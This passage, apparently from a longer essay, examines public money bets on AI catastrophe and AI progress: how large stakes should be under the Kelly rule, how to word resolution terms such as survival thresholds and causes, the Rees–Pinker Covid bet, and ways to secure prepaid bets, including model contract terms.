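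Colbourn wanted a large bet to attract attention. When commenters on Grilo's post suggested that a smaller one might have generated as much discussion, he replied that it wouldn't have had the same impact because Caplan and Yudkowsky had already made a bet. He said it had to be "a significant amount of money", and he was willing to go up to $250,000. One commenter took the long thread under the post as evidence that he was right. The growth bet of August 2026 also drew notice for its size. Marginal Revolution introduced it with "Wow!" and called it high-stakes.

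But who is betting may matter more than the sum. The $100 bet has been the model for every prepaid bet since, mainly because Caplan and Yudkowsky were well known and Caplan had a blog to announce it on. Colbourn had neither advantage, and a similar offer he made on X had found one taker in nearly a year, for about $30.

Some people also find small bets a waste of time. When Grilo advertised bets of up to $10,000 against rapid AI progress, a commenter, Ryan, replied that this was maybe too small to be worth it. He suggested that Grilo pay him $50,000 immediately, which Ryan would pay back as $75,000 if AI couldn't do the work of a typical senior software engineer by 2031. Even then, Ryan wasn't sure that working out the exact terms would be worth the effort. Grilo declined because $50,000 was a large fraction of his savings.

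### Arguments for a small one

Kwa thought a few hundred dollars was enough to start a good discussion on the forum. For large sums he preferred financial markets, where he expected better odds, for example on options that pay off if real interest rates become very high. This makes sense for someone betting for profit, if such a contract exists and pays while its owner can still use the money. It doesn't apply to someone who wants a named opponent on record, because the buyer of an option doesn't know who sold it.

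A bettor's reputation may also matter more to him than the money. Colbourn said he valued his reputation more than any sum he had offered to bet, and the terms of *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* describe the bet as an "honor commitment". If MacAskill is wrong in 2034, the public record of his error may bother him more than losing $10,000. Raising the stake from $500 to $5,000 gives such bettors little more incentive to think carefully.

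The strongest reason for keeping a prepaid bet small is that it is unsecured credit. Suppose a pessimist would find breaking her word as bad as losing $50,000. A debt of $20,000 is then fairly safe, because she would rather pay than default, but a debt of $500,000 is not, even if her character and her opinion of AI are the same.

Colbourn's experience suggests that lack of trust limits these sums in practice. After the bet with Grilo, several people offered to bet against him. One would consider $1,000 to $10,000 if Colbourn secured it against something like a building, and another would go to six figures. Colbourn said he was discussing similar amounts with a couple of people but was finding it difficult to guarantee his payment. His next two publicly announced deals brought in $5,000 and $250, far below $250,000.

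A reader commenting on Caplan's post announcing the $250 bet asked why pessimists don't bet far more, since doing so would easily improve their last years. One reason is that Caplan would have to lend them the money.

### The Kelly rule

Someone who bets for profit needs to stake enough to benefit from favourable odds without risking ruin. The usual guide is the Kelly rule. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) showed how fast a gambler with better information than the bookmaker can make his money grow.

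Suppose a bettor wins *b* dollars for each dollar staked, with probability *p*, and stakes a fraction *f* of his wealth. A win multiplies his wealth by 1 + *bf* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. Over many such bets, his average growth rate is

*p* ln(1 + *bf*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*)

Setting the derivative with respect to *f* to zero gives the fraction that maximises growth, in the form that *Bet Sizing at the Frontier* uses:

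*f* = (*bp* − (1 − *p*))/*b*

At even money, *b* is 1 and the formula reduces to 2*p* − 1. A bettor with a 60% chance of winning should therefore stake 20% of his wealth, which then grows by about 2% per bet. If he stakes 40%, his wealth shrinks slightly over time, even though each bet is in his favour.

People don't find this intuitive. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) gave 61 students and young finance professionals $25 each and half an hour to bet on a coin that they knew had a 60% chance of heads. Staking a constant 10% to 20% of their money on heads at each flip would have given each player a 95% chance of reaching the maximum payout of $250. Only 21% reached it, 28% lost almost everything, and 18 of the 61 players staked all they had on a single flip.

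Viswanathan (2016), in *Generalizing the Kelly Strategy*, showed that even this can be rational if the player has enough money outside the game. Kelly's formula gives the stake as a fraction of everything a person owns, and $25 may be a tiny part of that.

Measured this way, most bets on AI are very small. Caplan and Barnett staked $500 each, at even odds, on whether AI could get As on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterm exams by January 2029. That would be the Kelly stake for Barnett if he had $2,500 in total and thought his chance of winning was 60%. If he had $500,000, it would be the Kelly stake only if he thought his chance was 50.05%.

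At 4 to 1, the rule gives the two sides very different fractions. A bettor on MacAskill's side of the growth bet who gives explosive growth a 30% chance, 10 points above break-even, has *b* = 4 and should stake (1.2 − 0.7)/4, or 12.5% of his wealth. An opponent who gives it a 10% chance sees a 90% chance of winning 25 cents for each dollar at risk. With *b* = 0.25, she should stake (0.225 − 0.1)/0.25, or 50%. If both own $80,000, he should stake $10,000 and she should stake $40,000, which happen to be the sums MacAskill and Moll chose.

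Half of one's wealth is a lot to risk on an opinion about economic growth, and one reason to stake less is risk aversion, which means minding a loss more than one enjoys a gain of the same size. A Kelly bettor is already somewhat risk-averse, because maximising the logarithm of wealth means that losing half of it is as bad as doubling it is good. *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) places this attitude within a wider family, in which people differ in how strongly they dislike risk but keep the same attitude as they get richer. Haghani and Dewey think most people are more cautious than Kelly's rule assumes. Someone with twice the Kelly bettor's relative risk aversion would stake 10% of their wealth on the 60% coin instead of 20%.

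Someone betting money meant for charity may have reason to stake more, because charities can usually put the last dollar to nearly as good use as the first. If MacAskill wins, Moll will send the $40,000 to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks. That would be a small part of all funding for such work.

The other reason to stake less is that nobody knows the true probability. Remmelt got odds of 5 to 1. At those odds, his first estimate of 25% gives a Kelly stake of 10% of his wealth, but at his revised estimate of one in eight, he shouldn't have bet at all. Many gamblers stake half the Kelly fraction to leave more room for error. On the 60% coin, this gives up only about a quarter of the growth.

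### Why the rule fails for extinction

The LessWrong question *what is the alpha in one bit of evidence* considers how much someone who is nearly alone in expecting extinction should invest in that belief. In its example, a share will be worth either $10 or nothing tomorrow. The market gives the $10 outcome a 0.1% chance, so the share costs a cent, but the investor gives it a 50% chance. Under Kelly's rule, he should spend almost exactly half his money on the share. The only person who replied pointed out that such positions wouldn't pay off in most doom scenarios.

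The first term in the growth formula depends on the money a bettor has after winning. If the bettor wins only when everyone is dead, that money has no value, so the term drops out and leaves (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*). The best stake is then zero, however large *p* is.

Kelly's rule still fails for the pessimist even if the bet is prepaid. The formula is based only on her wealth at the end, and if she is alive then, she has to repay more than she received, so the rule implies that she should never accept a prepayment. Stein-Perlman described the underlying problem in the comments on Grilo's post, writing that people seem to add up bankroll when what matters is consumption.

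A calculation based on spending gives more sensible results. Suppose a pessimist has $30,000 to spend before the deadline and, if humanity survives, $60,000 to spend in an equally long period afterwards. She can move money between the periods only by betting, at a repayment multiple of 2. If she accepts a prepayment of *S*, she has 30,000 + *S* to spend before the deadline and 60,000 − 2*S* after it. She values each period's spending by its logarithm, as a Kelly bettor values wealth, and weights the second period by 1 − *p*, her chance of living to see it.

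| Her probability of extinction | Best prepayment |
|---|---|
| 0% | $0 |
| 25% | $4,300 |
| 50% | $10,000 |
| 90% | $24,500 |

Even at 90%, she shouldn't promise everything she will have, because she would be destitute if she were wrong. The figures also depend heavily on her finances. If she had $60,000 to spend in each period, she would want no prepayment at 50%.

For the optimist, Kelly's rule fails for a different reason. The only way he can lose money he could have used is if the pessimist defaults while both are alive. Grilo's estimates imply a default risk of 10%. If Colbourn paid, Grilo would gain 67 cents for each dollar his stock fund would otherwise have produced (2/1.2 − 1). With *b* = 0.67 and *p* = 0.9, the rule sets his payment to Colbourn at 75% of his savings.

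This would be reckless, because the rule treats the chance of winning as fixed, but a borrower is less likely to repay a large debt than a small one. If lending that much raised the default risk to 30%, the Kelly stake would fall to 25%, and at a 40% risk it would be zero.

### Stake and edge

A bettor's edge is the average gain he expects for each dollar he stakes. Remmelt's first estimate gave him an edge of 50 cents, and Abramovitch's gave him 15 cents. Manheim thought his unemployment bet with Grilo was close to fair, so he expected an edge close to zero. Grilo had first offered him $10,000 against $5,000. Manheim cut this to $2,000 against $1,000, which left his edge per dollar unchanged.

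Dan Keys, who commented on Grilo's post, wanted people to bet only when they expected a large profit. He argued that people who regard betting on their beliefs as a virtue can become so eager to bet that they accept roughly neutral odds, which wastes most of the benefit of betting in public. Kwa agreed. Grilo was by then offering 2 to 1 on the same threshold for 2029, so Kwa thought Manheim should have got at least 3 to 1 for 2027, which would have been a better signal of the midpoint between them.

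Suppose Manheim's estimate was 35% and Grilo's was 15%. The midpoint is 25%, or odds of 3 to 1. If they bet at those odds, readers who assume that bettors split the difference would correctly infer the midpoint. If they bet at 2 to 1, the same readers would wrongly infer a midpoint of 33%, because Manheim would have given up nearly all of his edge to get the bet made.

A larger stake does little to make up for this. At even odds, a bettor with Kelly's attitude to risk who stakes 1% of his wealth needs only a 50.25% chance of winning for the bet to be worth taking. If he stakes 20%, he needs 55%. But if he risks $90 to win $10, he needs more than 90%, even though the sum is trivial. The odds he accepts are therefore much better evidence of his beliefs than the amount he stakes.

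Caplan's bets show how loosely the size of a stake can track confidence. He scoffs at extinction from AI, yet he has put only $100 and $250 into bets against it. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan explains that he will owe $5,000 to Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, if the world economy changes drastically, for better or worse, by the end of 2044. In that bet, he doesn't have to pay a pessimist upfront.

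### Choosing a sum

The bettors should agree on the odds before the amount. Each should check that the bet would still look profitable if his estimate moved several percentage points towards the other side's. If it wouldn't, he needs better odds or a different event.

The stake should also depend on the bettor's wealth. For an event that both sides will survive, a sensible upper limit is half the Kelly fraction, calculated from the more cautious estimate. For a prepaid bet, the pessimist should work out how much she could repay if her investments did badly. If that is $12,000 and she must repay twice what she receives, she shouldn't accept more than $6,000.

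The optimist then asks how much he would lend this person for the same number of years without security. If his answer is $4,000, that becomes the limit, unless she can offer security.

Within those limits, the right sum depends on the purpose. A pessimist raising money for a campaign should take the full $4,000. Two people who want a prediction on record can bet $300 and reuse existing terms, as Caplan and Colbourn did, rather than draft their own. Someone who wants to demonstrate conviction should choose a sum that would hurt to lose and publish roughly what share of their annual income it represents, because readers can't judge the sacrifice from the dollar figure alone.

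## Defining the catastrophe and settling the bet

Colbourn and Caplan reused the resolution terms that Yudkowsky wrote for his $100 bet with Caplan. Resolution terms are the written rules on what counts as winning, what evidence is accepted, when the bet ends and who judges it. Yudkowsky's are unusually detailed for a bet of that size, and most of the clauses address a dispute that he and Caplan could otherwise have had in 2030.

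### The 2017 terms, clause by clause

Yudkowsky owes the money unless "nonaligned" AI ends the world before midnight GMT at the start of 1 January 2030. Under the terms Caplan published, the world counts as ended only if no biological humans are left on the surface of the Earth and an AI outside human control is diverting most of humanity's "cosmic endowment" to things of little human value. The cosmic endowment is the resources people could one day have used across the universe.

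The condition about biological humans prevents a dispute over how bad things have to get for Yudkowsky to win. Without it, he could claim that the world had effectively ended once an AI seized power, or once only a few thousand people were left. With it, one living person is enough for Caplan to win, and Caplan calls this the central term of the bet. The word "biological" stops Caplan from counting digital copies of people as survivors. "Surface" is less well chosen because, read literally, it excludes people in a deep bunker or on Mars.

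The endowment is what Yudkowsky himself cares about. It would affect the outcome if everyone had chosen to become digital under an AI that served them well. No biological humans would remain, but Caplan would win because the resources would be going to something worthwhile. In unclear cases, a third party acceptable to both men decides and must give the endowment the most weight. But if anyone who hasn't been uploaded is still running around, Caplan wins without a ruling.

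The bet also covers only a catastrophe caused by AI. If a natural pandemic killed everyone, Caplan would technically win but couldn't collect. The cause could affect payment only if no humans were left on the Earth's surface but someone could still pay, such as a digital copy or a colonist on another planet.

Another clause covers deliberate destruction. If a dictator orders an AI to kill everyone and it obeys, Caplan wins, because a human who controlled the AI wanted that result and got it. Caplan doesn't win if someone builds an AI because he thinks it's a great idea and turns it loose. A general who told an AI to destroy one country and then lost control of it wouldn't meet the test either. The clause therefore keeps the two men from arguing afterwards about whether every human misuse of AI counts as nonaligned AI.

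The clause on simulation and deception stops Yudkowsky from claiming in 2030 that the world ended in 2028 and everyone is now living in a copy of it, or that an AI is hiding the truth. No evidence could disprove such claims. Under the clause, the world hasn't ended if people seem to be going about their lives and nobody definitely knows of anything "AGI-ish" having happened. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work as well as people can.) But by 2030 people may well know that something AGI-ish has happened, and then the clause would not strictly apply.

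The clause on heirs settles whether a death cancels the debt, and it protects relatives who inherited $200 or less from having to pay. It has a small flaw, because the debt grows with inflation but the $200 threshold doesn't. After 40% inflation, someone who inherited $210 would owe $280.

The clause on a failed price index gives the purpose of the adjustment, which is for Caplan to get back twice what he bet, without anything making the sum "ludicrously small or large". A third party can use that purpose to choose another index, but the terms don't name the third party or set out what happens if the two men can't agree on one.

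### Four survival thresholds

The later bets and gifts use simpler tests. Grilo is owed money if Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027. Colbourn's gifts to bruce fall due only if more than a billion biological humans are alive on each of two dates. NickLaing, commenting on bruce's post, offered a similar deal with a threshold of five billion. The table shows who would win in three situations, starting from a population of about eight billion.

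| Optimist is repaid if | AI kills half of humanity | People survive, but AI controls their future | A pandemic or nuclear war kills 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any biological human is on the Earth's surface | Optimist | Optimist | Optimist |
| The pessimist or any heir is alive | Optimist, unless they are all among the dead | Optimist | Depends on who survives |
| More than 1 billion people are alive | Optimist | Optimist | Pessimist |
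| More than 5 billion people are alive | Pessimist | Optimist | Pessimist |

Grilo's test is easy to check because the people who must be alive are the ones who would have to pay. But its result depends partly on luck. Suppose Colbourn has two heirs and each of the three independently faces the same risk of death as everyone else. The chance that all three die is 12.5% if half of humanity dies, and 73% if 90% does. The three could also die in a car crash, which would cancel the debt without any global catastrophe.

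NickLaing doubted that moving the population threshold from one billion to five billion would make much difference, because a disaster that cut the population to five billion would probably cut it to one billion too. That is plausible if an AI sets out to kill everyone, but much less so for a war or a virus outbreak that eventually ends.

Only the 2017 terms require AI to be the cause of the catastrophe. Under the other three tests, a nuclear war could release Colbourn from his debt even if AI had nothing to do with it. Leaving out the cause improves the pessimist's terms slightly, and neither side has to investigate what caused the catastrophe.

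All four tests rely on counting survivors, so they can't detect an outcome in which AI takes control of the future but leaves people alive. The optimist would win the bet in that case, although many pessimists would call it a catastrophe.

Caplan's bet with Karnofsky comes closer. Karnofsky wins if, in any year up to the end of 2044, world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Under the terms in Caplan's announcement, output includes "weird" production that official statistics might miss. Karnofsky's example is misaligned AI systems that make huge quantities of things for their own purposes, without enriching people or attacking them. He could therefore win, and collect, in a world that people no longer controlled. He would also win if any disaster halved world output, or if AI made everyone rich, so his winning wouldn't show that anything had gone wrong.

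### A million casualties

Bets on smaller catastrophes leave more people alive to collect, but they are harder to settle. The best example began when Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, predicted on the website Long Bets that "bioterror or bioerror will lead to one million casualties in a single event". The casualties had to occur within a six-month period starting no later than 31 December 2020. In 2017 the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker bet $400 against him, with the winnings going to charity.

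Rees used "bioerror" to mean an accident as harmful as a terrorist attack. The casualty count would be the highest figure from the World Health Organization, the US Centers for Disease Control or a body the terms called only "BPHS". It should "ideally" include people who needed hospital treatment and leave out indirect deaths. Bob Ostertag, who copied the terms into a blog post in 2020, called this "a precise measure". The terms had no rule for deciding whether an outbreak was natural.

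Covid-19 then killed far more than a million people. The Star's *The next global disaster is on its way, and we aren’t ready* (2021) cites a count of 1.8 million deaths in 2020 and says the total could pass five million by August 2021, or nine million on a revised estimate. The difference between five and nine million didn't matter to Rees and Pinker, because both were well above their threshold. If they had bet on seven million deaths, the winner would have depended on which estimate they used.

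The article declared Rees the winner, but he and Pinker hadn't agreed on who won. In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), the two men explain that the bet excluded natural pandemics and that Pinker wouldn't have taken it otherwise. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts thought the virus had jumped from animals to people, which would have made Pinker the winner. But neither man thought they could dismiss a leak from a Wuhan laboratory, so they agreed by email to wait. By June they thought the bet might never be settled, because the science was uncertain and the Chinese authorities were secretive.

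In 2022 Rees and Pinker chose a new rule. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both men, Rees would win if at least two public health agencies from a list of 11 said by the end of 2024 that a lab leak was more likely than not. In *Betting men*, a letter to the *Spectator*, Pinker (2024) says they took the criterion and the deadline from a forecasting question on Metaculus. He admits that the original bet was "too-vague-to-settle", because neither man had expected the cause to be so unclear. The Metaculus question, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), resolved to "no", so Pinker won.

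Yet by then both men thought a lab leak was the likelier explanation. Rees told Ridley that the odds had shifted towards a laboratory origin, and Pinker put the probability at 0.6. Pinker won because the rule counted silence from the agencies as a "no", and they had little reason to speak. When Ridley went through the list of agencies a few weeks before the deadline, the American one had taken no position, the Chinese one was never going to blame a Chinese laboratory, and Public Health England no longer existed. Even Rees had told him he hoped nobody would ever find out the origin, because identifying a culprit would worsen relations between the United States and China.

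A slightly different rule would have reversed the result. Fortune (2025) reports that the US Energy Department and the FBI both favoured a lab leak in 2023, and that the CIA came to the same view, with low confidence, a few weeks after the bet's deadline. If the bet had required any two US government agencies to favour a lab leak, Rees would have won in 2023. If it had required a majority of US intelligence agencies, he would still have lost, since Metaculus' *By 2025, will a majority of US Intelligence Community organizations support* (2021) also resolved to "no".

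### When nobody can agree on the cause

The cause of an AI disaster could be just as hard to establish. Suppose a terrorist uses a chatbot to help design a virus that kills two million people. The optimist will blame the terrorist, and the pessimist will say he couldn't have done it without the AI. If investigators can't recover the chat logs, nobody may know how much the AI helped. The company that built it will have an incentive to play down its part.

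The easiest solution is to let any cause count, as bruce and Colbourn did, but the outcome is then weaker evidence about AI. Suppose the pessimist gives an AI disaster of the agreed size a 10% chance, the optimist gives it 0.1%, and both add 2% for all other causes. If the bet covers only AI and the disaster happens, an observer who began by trusting the two equally should place 99% of that trust in the pessimist. If any cause counts, the pessimist's share should be 85% (12/14.1), which is still high because other disasters on that scale are rare. It would be far lower for a bet on only 10,000 deaths, since earthquakes and wars kill that many quite often.

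Bettors can also agree to settle a bet by other people's opinions. In August 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, announced in *Open Thread 446* that he had won $250,000 on the origin of Covid. The bet was on whether two years of new evidence would lead polls of superforecasters to favour a lab leak. The latest poll favoured a natural origin at about the same rate as before. A poll produces an answer as long as someone conducts it. But Alexander says he was betting that people rarely change their minds and that decisive evidence rarely appears four to six years after an event, at least as much as he was betting on the origin of the virus.

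Judges can examine the evidence itself, but good ones are expensive. *Practically-A-Book Review* describes an earlier $100,000 debate on the same question, in which the two sides paid two judges $5,000 each for about 100 hours of work. That total of $10,000 is reasonable for a $100,000 bet, but it is twenty times the $500 that Colbourn owes Caplan in 2030.

Karnofsky let Caplan, his opponent, judge the bet for free. Caplan needs only to find it "plausible" that output crossed one of the two thresholds, so a close result should go to Karnofsky. If output reached 3.99 times its 2024 level, just short of the target, Karnofsky would still have a good claim, because nobody can measure world output that accurately. The arrangement works only if Karnofsky is right to trust Caplan, who has a reputation for honest betting to protect. If either man dies or becomes incapacitated, nobody pays, but one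 of three substitutes named by Caplan will still declare a winner.

### Sources that change or stop

Bettors who don't want a judge often rely on somebody else's definition. In January 2025 Grilo offered to pay $10,000 if a Metaculus question about superintelligent AI resolved unambiguously by the end of 2028. If it hadn't resolved by then, the other side would pay him $10,000. Both sums would rise with inflation.

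The Metaculus question, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* by casens (2021), measures the time between the first "weak" AGI and the first superintelligence. A commenter on Grilo's offer complained that a system that clearly wasn't general could meet Metaculus's definition of AGI. Grilo answered that his bet concerned superintelligence. The commenter replied that Metaculus still needed a date for weak AGI, so a superintelligence could arrive without the question resolving clearly. Grilo said nobody would pay in that case, so the ambiguity reduced the bet's value equally for both sides.

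That is true if Metaculus formally declares the question ambiguous. But the question stays open until 2150, and Metaculus doesn't have to decide anything by 2028. If its staff were still arguing about the date of weak AGI on 31 December, the question would be unresolved and Grilo would be owed $10,000, even if a superintelligence were already operating. The delay would help him just as the health agencies' silence helped Pinker.

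Helm-Burger, who had taken Barnett's 2030 bet, relied on Metaculus in a similar way. His *A bet for Samo Burja* offered $1,000 against $100 that AGI would arrive within five years, and suggested a Metaculus question as a reasonable default. A reader objected that the post didn't lay out the criteria. Because people can read the question differently or edit it later, bettors should copy its text into their own terms instead of only linking to it. They should also say what happens if Metaculus hasn't resolved the question by their deadline.

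Official statistics are safer, though they can fail too. Under the announcement of Grilo's unemployment bet with Manheim, a reader asked what would happen if there were no reliable data by 2027. Grilo replied that the bet would stand as long as FRED, the Federal Reserve's online database, reported a rate, even an unreliable one. If it didn't, they could use a similar source. Manheim was more worried that the figures would stop for political reasons, in which case he expected that he and Grilo would either choose an arbiter or call the bet off. Grilo agreed to do the same if they both thought the rate's definition or reliability had changed significantly. They didn't say what would happen if only one of them thought so.

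Two months later, the government cancelled its October 2025 jobs report after a six-week shutdown. President Trump had fired the head of the statistics bureau that summer after a disappointing jobs report, but she saw no conspiracy in the cancellation. She explained that the bureau couldn't conduct its household survey, the source of the unemployment rate, retroactively (Associated Press, in Fortune, 2025).

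If this happened in 2027, one missing month could decide the bet. Suppose the other eleven months averaged 7.98%. Manheim would lose if the two men averaged only those eleven, but a true rate of 8.3% in the missing month would have brought the yearly average just above 8%. They could avoid the argument by agreeing now to average whichever months are published.

The shutdown also left no consumer price index for October 2025, and most of the bets on AI use that index to adjust what the loser owes. The US government had a fallback ready for its own inflation-linked debt. The investment firm NISA explains that if the index is a month late, the Treasury extends the last published figure at its average monthly rate over the previous year:

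October index = September index × (September index / September index one year earlier)^(1/12)

Prices had been rising at about 3% a year, so the formula added 0.25% for the month. The US Treasury's *Treasury uses Index Contingency Provisions for Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities* gives the result as 325.604. Nobody had to negotiate because the rule was already in the contract. Bettors can add the same rule to their own contract in one sentence, although it would estimate prices poorly after a catastrophe that made them rise sharply.

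### A checklist and model terms

| Item | What to settle before any money changes hands |
|---|---|
| Event | A threshold that people could still check with poor data |
| Cause | Whether any cause counts and, if not, whether a person who uses AI to kill counts as AI |
| Date | The hour and time zone, and whether harm that starts before the deadline but continues after it counts |
| Source | One named publication, with its definition copied into the terms |
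| Fallback source | What replaces a figure that is late, discontinued or redefined |
| Arbiter | Someone who has agreed to serve, a substitute, and who pays them |
| Ambiguity | Who gets what if the evidence stays unclear |
| Early settlement | Whether a concession is final, and how soon the loser must pay |
| Death of a party | Whether the estate takes over or the bet lapses |

The model terms below are for a prepaid bet between Ann, a pessimist, and Ben, an optimist. They count deaths from any cause, because few disasters other than an AI catastrophe could kill three billion people in five years. If Ann mainly fears an AI that would take control but keep everyone alive, she should instead bet on something like Karnofsky's measure of output.

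1. On 1 January 2027 Ben paid Ann $1,000. Ann owes Ben $2,000, adjusted for inflation, if at least 5 billion biological humans are alive anywhere at 00:00 GMT on 1 January 2032. If fewer are alive, she owes him nothing. Any payment is due by 31 July 2032.
2. Any cause of death counts. It makes no difference who or what controls governments or AI systems. Digital copies of people don't count as humans.
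3. Ann and Ben will use the latest United Nations estimate of the population on that date, as it stands on 30 June 2032. They will measure inflation by the US consumer price index for all urban consumers, from January 2027 to December 2031.
4. If there is no United Nations estimate, the arbiter will use the best evidence available. If a price figure is missing, Ann and Ben will extend the last one at its average monthly rate over the previous year. If a publisher changes a definition and this would change the winner, the arbiter will apply the old definition.
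5. Clara will settle any dispute, and Dev will replace her if she can't. Both have agreed to serve, and neither has money on the result. Ann and Ben will share the cost equally and accept the decision as final.
6. If the arbiter is less than 75% sure who has won, Ann will return the original $1,000, adjusted for inflation, and the bet will end.
7. Either side may concede in writing at any time. A concession is final, whatever happens later. If Ann concedes, she will pay within 90 days, with inflation measured to the latest published month.
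8. If Ann or Ben dies, their estate takes their place. Ann's estate will never owe more than it is worth.

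## Making the promise hold: reputation, collateral and the gift deed template

Terms like Ann and Ben's settle who owes the money, but they don't make Ann pay it. In an ordinary bet, such as Grilo and Manheim's on unemployment, neither man pays until both know the result, and either could lose and then default. In a prepaid bet, only the pessimist can default, because the optimist has already paid. He therefore has nothing to withhold if she doesn't pay.

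Her fear of catastrophe tempts her to spend everything before the deadline, and it also makes her reputation worth less to her. Suppose a reputation for paying her debts is worth $5,000 a year to her. Over twenty years, discounted at 5%, that comes to about $62,000, so she would be foolish to lose it by defaulting on a $20,000 debt. But if she thinks each year has an even chance of being humanity's last, she can expect only one more full year on average, worth $5,000. She may still pay, but the optimist would be relying on her to do so because she thinks it is right.

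### Reputation

The 2024 bet is unsecured. Grilo and Colbourn typed their full names under the terms, which Grilo calls "informal signatures". Grilo relied on what he knew of Colbourn and what Colbourn had told him about his finances. Colbourn rarely held much cash, but he thought his net worth in 2027 would probably be between $500,000 and $100 million, assuming no upheaval from AI. Even the lower figure is about twenty times what he will owe. But the estimate is his own, and much of his wealth is in start-ups and cryptocurrency.

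Reputation secures a bet best among people who know each other. Colbourn wrote that he would like to bet against an "e/acc", someone who wants AI development to go faster. He thought a bet with a person who dismissed his fears would send a stronger signal than one with a fellow effective altruist. But such an opponent has less reason to trust him, and Colbourn has less standing to lose among that opponent's friends. He admitted that he couldn't expect people to take his word for it.

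A record of earlier bets may help. By 2024 Colbourn had tried and failed to interest Caplan in a bet. When Caplan accepted one in 2026, Colbourn had already made two public arrangements, though Caplan still risked only $250.

Publicity helps too, because more people will notice a default. Remmelt publicly repeated his commitment after he came to expect that he would lose his bet on an AI crash. A reader of Remmelt and Abramovitch's announcement opened a Manifold market on the result, so its traders have a reason to check who won. The parties to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, who use no escrow, can probably count on this kind of attention, but two little-known forum users can't.

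### Houses, escrow and cryptocurrency

A mortgage on the pessimist's house gives the optimist much better protection. She can still live in the house or rent it out, but he can force a sale if she doesn't pay. This avoids the main drawback of setting cash aside, because she would have kept the house anyway. Colbourn owned a house in Manchester that he let through Airbnb, and Grilo looked into a contract that would use it as collateral.

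Jason, who also commented on Remmelt's bet, warned them that this might just be a balloon loan secured on a house. Like Sumner, he pointed out that extinction would cancel any ordinary debt too. If a court treated it as a loan, the bet would have to comply with mortgage lending rules, which prescribe formalities and may limit the interest rate. A bettor would also be paid only after any bank that already had a mortgage on the house. In many places it is hard to force the sale of someone's main home, but Colbourn didn't live in this one.

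Colbourn had heard from someone who had consulted a lawyer that such a contract wouldn't be enforceable. In the end, Grilo went ahead without the house.

Even a legally sound mortgage is worth arranging only for a large bet. If the legal work costs $3,000, it uses up 30% of a $10,000 prepayment but only about 1% of a $250,000 one. The commenter who would bet $1,000 to $10,000 with a building as collateral wanted the most expensive safeguard for some of the smallest bets.

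Escrow is a simpler arrangement, in which a third party holds money until the result and then pays the winner. If Colbourn had deposited the whole repayment, Grilo would have had little reason to worry about being paid, but Colbourn would have locked up more money than he received.

A partial deposit is a compromise, though an expensive one. Suppose Colbourn had put €5,000 of Grilo's €10,000 into escrow. At 5% a year after inflation, it would have grown to about €6,000 by January 2028. Grilo could have accepted a 57% chance that Colbourn would pay nothing more, compared with 40% under the actual terms. But Colbourn would have had only €5,000 to give to PauseAI and would still have owed €14,000 at the end, raising his yearly real rate from 21% to 32%.

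Colbourn also considered smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold cryptocurrency and pay it out under fixed rules. He preferred to keep his money in cryptocurrency, so locking some up would cost him less than locking up cash. But the price of cryptocurrency can collapse, so the contract has to hold far more than the debt. If the coins might lose 70% of their value, securing $20,000 takes about $67,000 worth. As Colbourn pointed out in the comments on Grilo's post, he would get the surplus back, but he couldn't use it in the meantime.

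A bet on extinction suits a smart contract unusually well in one respect, because the contract can settle it without any check on whether humanity has survived. The program can release the coins to the optimist on the agreed date, since the payment makes no difference if everyone is dead. A bet that depends on whether a billion people survive needs someone to report the result, and both sides have to trust that person as well as the code.

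### Paying in donations

Colbourn thought donations made trust easier and used them in both 2024 and 2025. The optimist pays the campaign directly, so he knows the pessimist won't spend the money on himself. When a commenter asked whether people would make the same bet if the pessimist could spend the money as he liked, Grilo replied that he was more confident of repayment because Colbourn's motive was altruistic. That is a reasonable judgement of character, but Sasha's argument for deliberate default applies most strongly to an altruist who thinks the money could save the world.

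If the repayment also goes to a charity, the charity can confirm that it arrived. But the original donation doesn't secure the repayment, because once PauseAI has spent the optimist's money, he depends on the pessimist's other assets to be repaid.

### The conditional gift of March 2025

bruce announced his arrangement with Colbourn on 13 March 2025. He had donated $5,000 to PauseAI US, the charity Colbourn chose. "Separately", Colbourn had promised to give $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, either to bruce or to a charity of bruce's choice. Each gift is due only if more than one billion biological humans are alive at the time.

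Both sums rise with inflation. When NickLaing asked what this meant, bruce explained in a comment that they were in 2025 dollars and gave the illustration that $1,000 in 2000 was worth about $1,200 now. US consumer prices have risen by more than 80% since 2000. Mistakes like this are why an agreement should name a price index.

The two gifts add up to $7,500, or 1.5 times the donation. To find the yearly real rate *r*, we discount each gift by the number of years until it is due and set the total equal to $5,000:

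5,000 = 3,125/(1 + *r*)^1.3 + 4,375/(1 + *r*)^2.8

The solution is about 21%, almost the same as in Grilo's bet.

| | Grilo, 2024 | bruce, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment multiple | 2 | 1.5 |
| Years until repayment | 3.67 | 1.3 and 2.8 |
| Yearly real rate | 21% | 21% |
| Chance of non-repayment the optimist can accept, if he could otherwise earn 5% | 40% | 26% |

The last row assumes that bruce's two gifts are equally likely to fail.

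bruce wrote that the implied odds were "less favourable than Vasco's bet", meaning Grilo's, for reasons on Colbourn's side that had nothing to do with timing. The yearly rates don't support this. He may have been comparing the multiples instead. If we ignore interest, a multiple of 1.5 breaks even at a one-in-three chance of non-repayment, and a multiple of 2 at one in two. He added that the implied odds were still higher than his own best guess, so on this reading he put the chance of catastrophe below one third.

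bruce can tolerate less risk than Grilo because his money is at risk for less time. The first gift would return 62.5% of his donation after sixteen months. If it didn't arrive, he would know that something was wrong eighteen months before the larger gift fell due.

The first due date has now passed, and there is no public record of whether Colbourn made the gift. We would expect this silence if he paid on time, since people rarely announce that they have settled a debt. But it weakens the protection that publicity offers, because readers can't hold a default against him if they never hear about it.

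According to bruce, Colbourn wanted more deals of this kind, preferably with donors who wouldn't otherwise support PauseAI. With other donors, he would be paying 21% a year for money the campaign would have received anyway.

### What a deed adds

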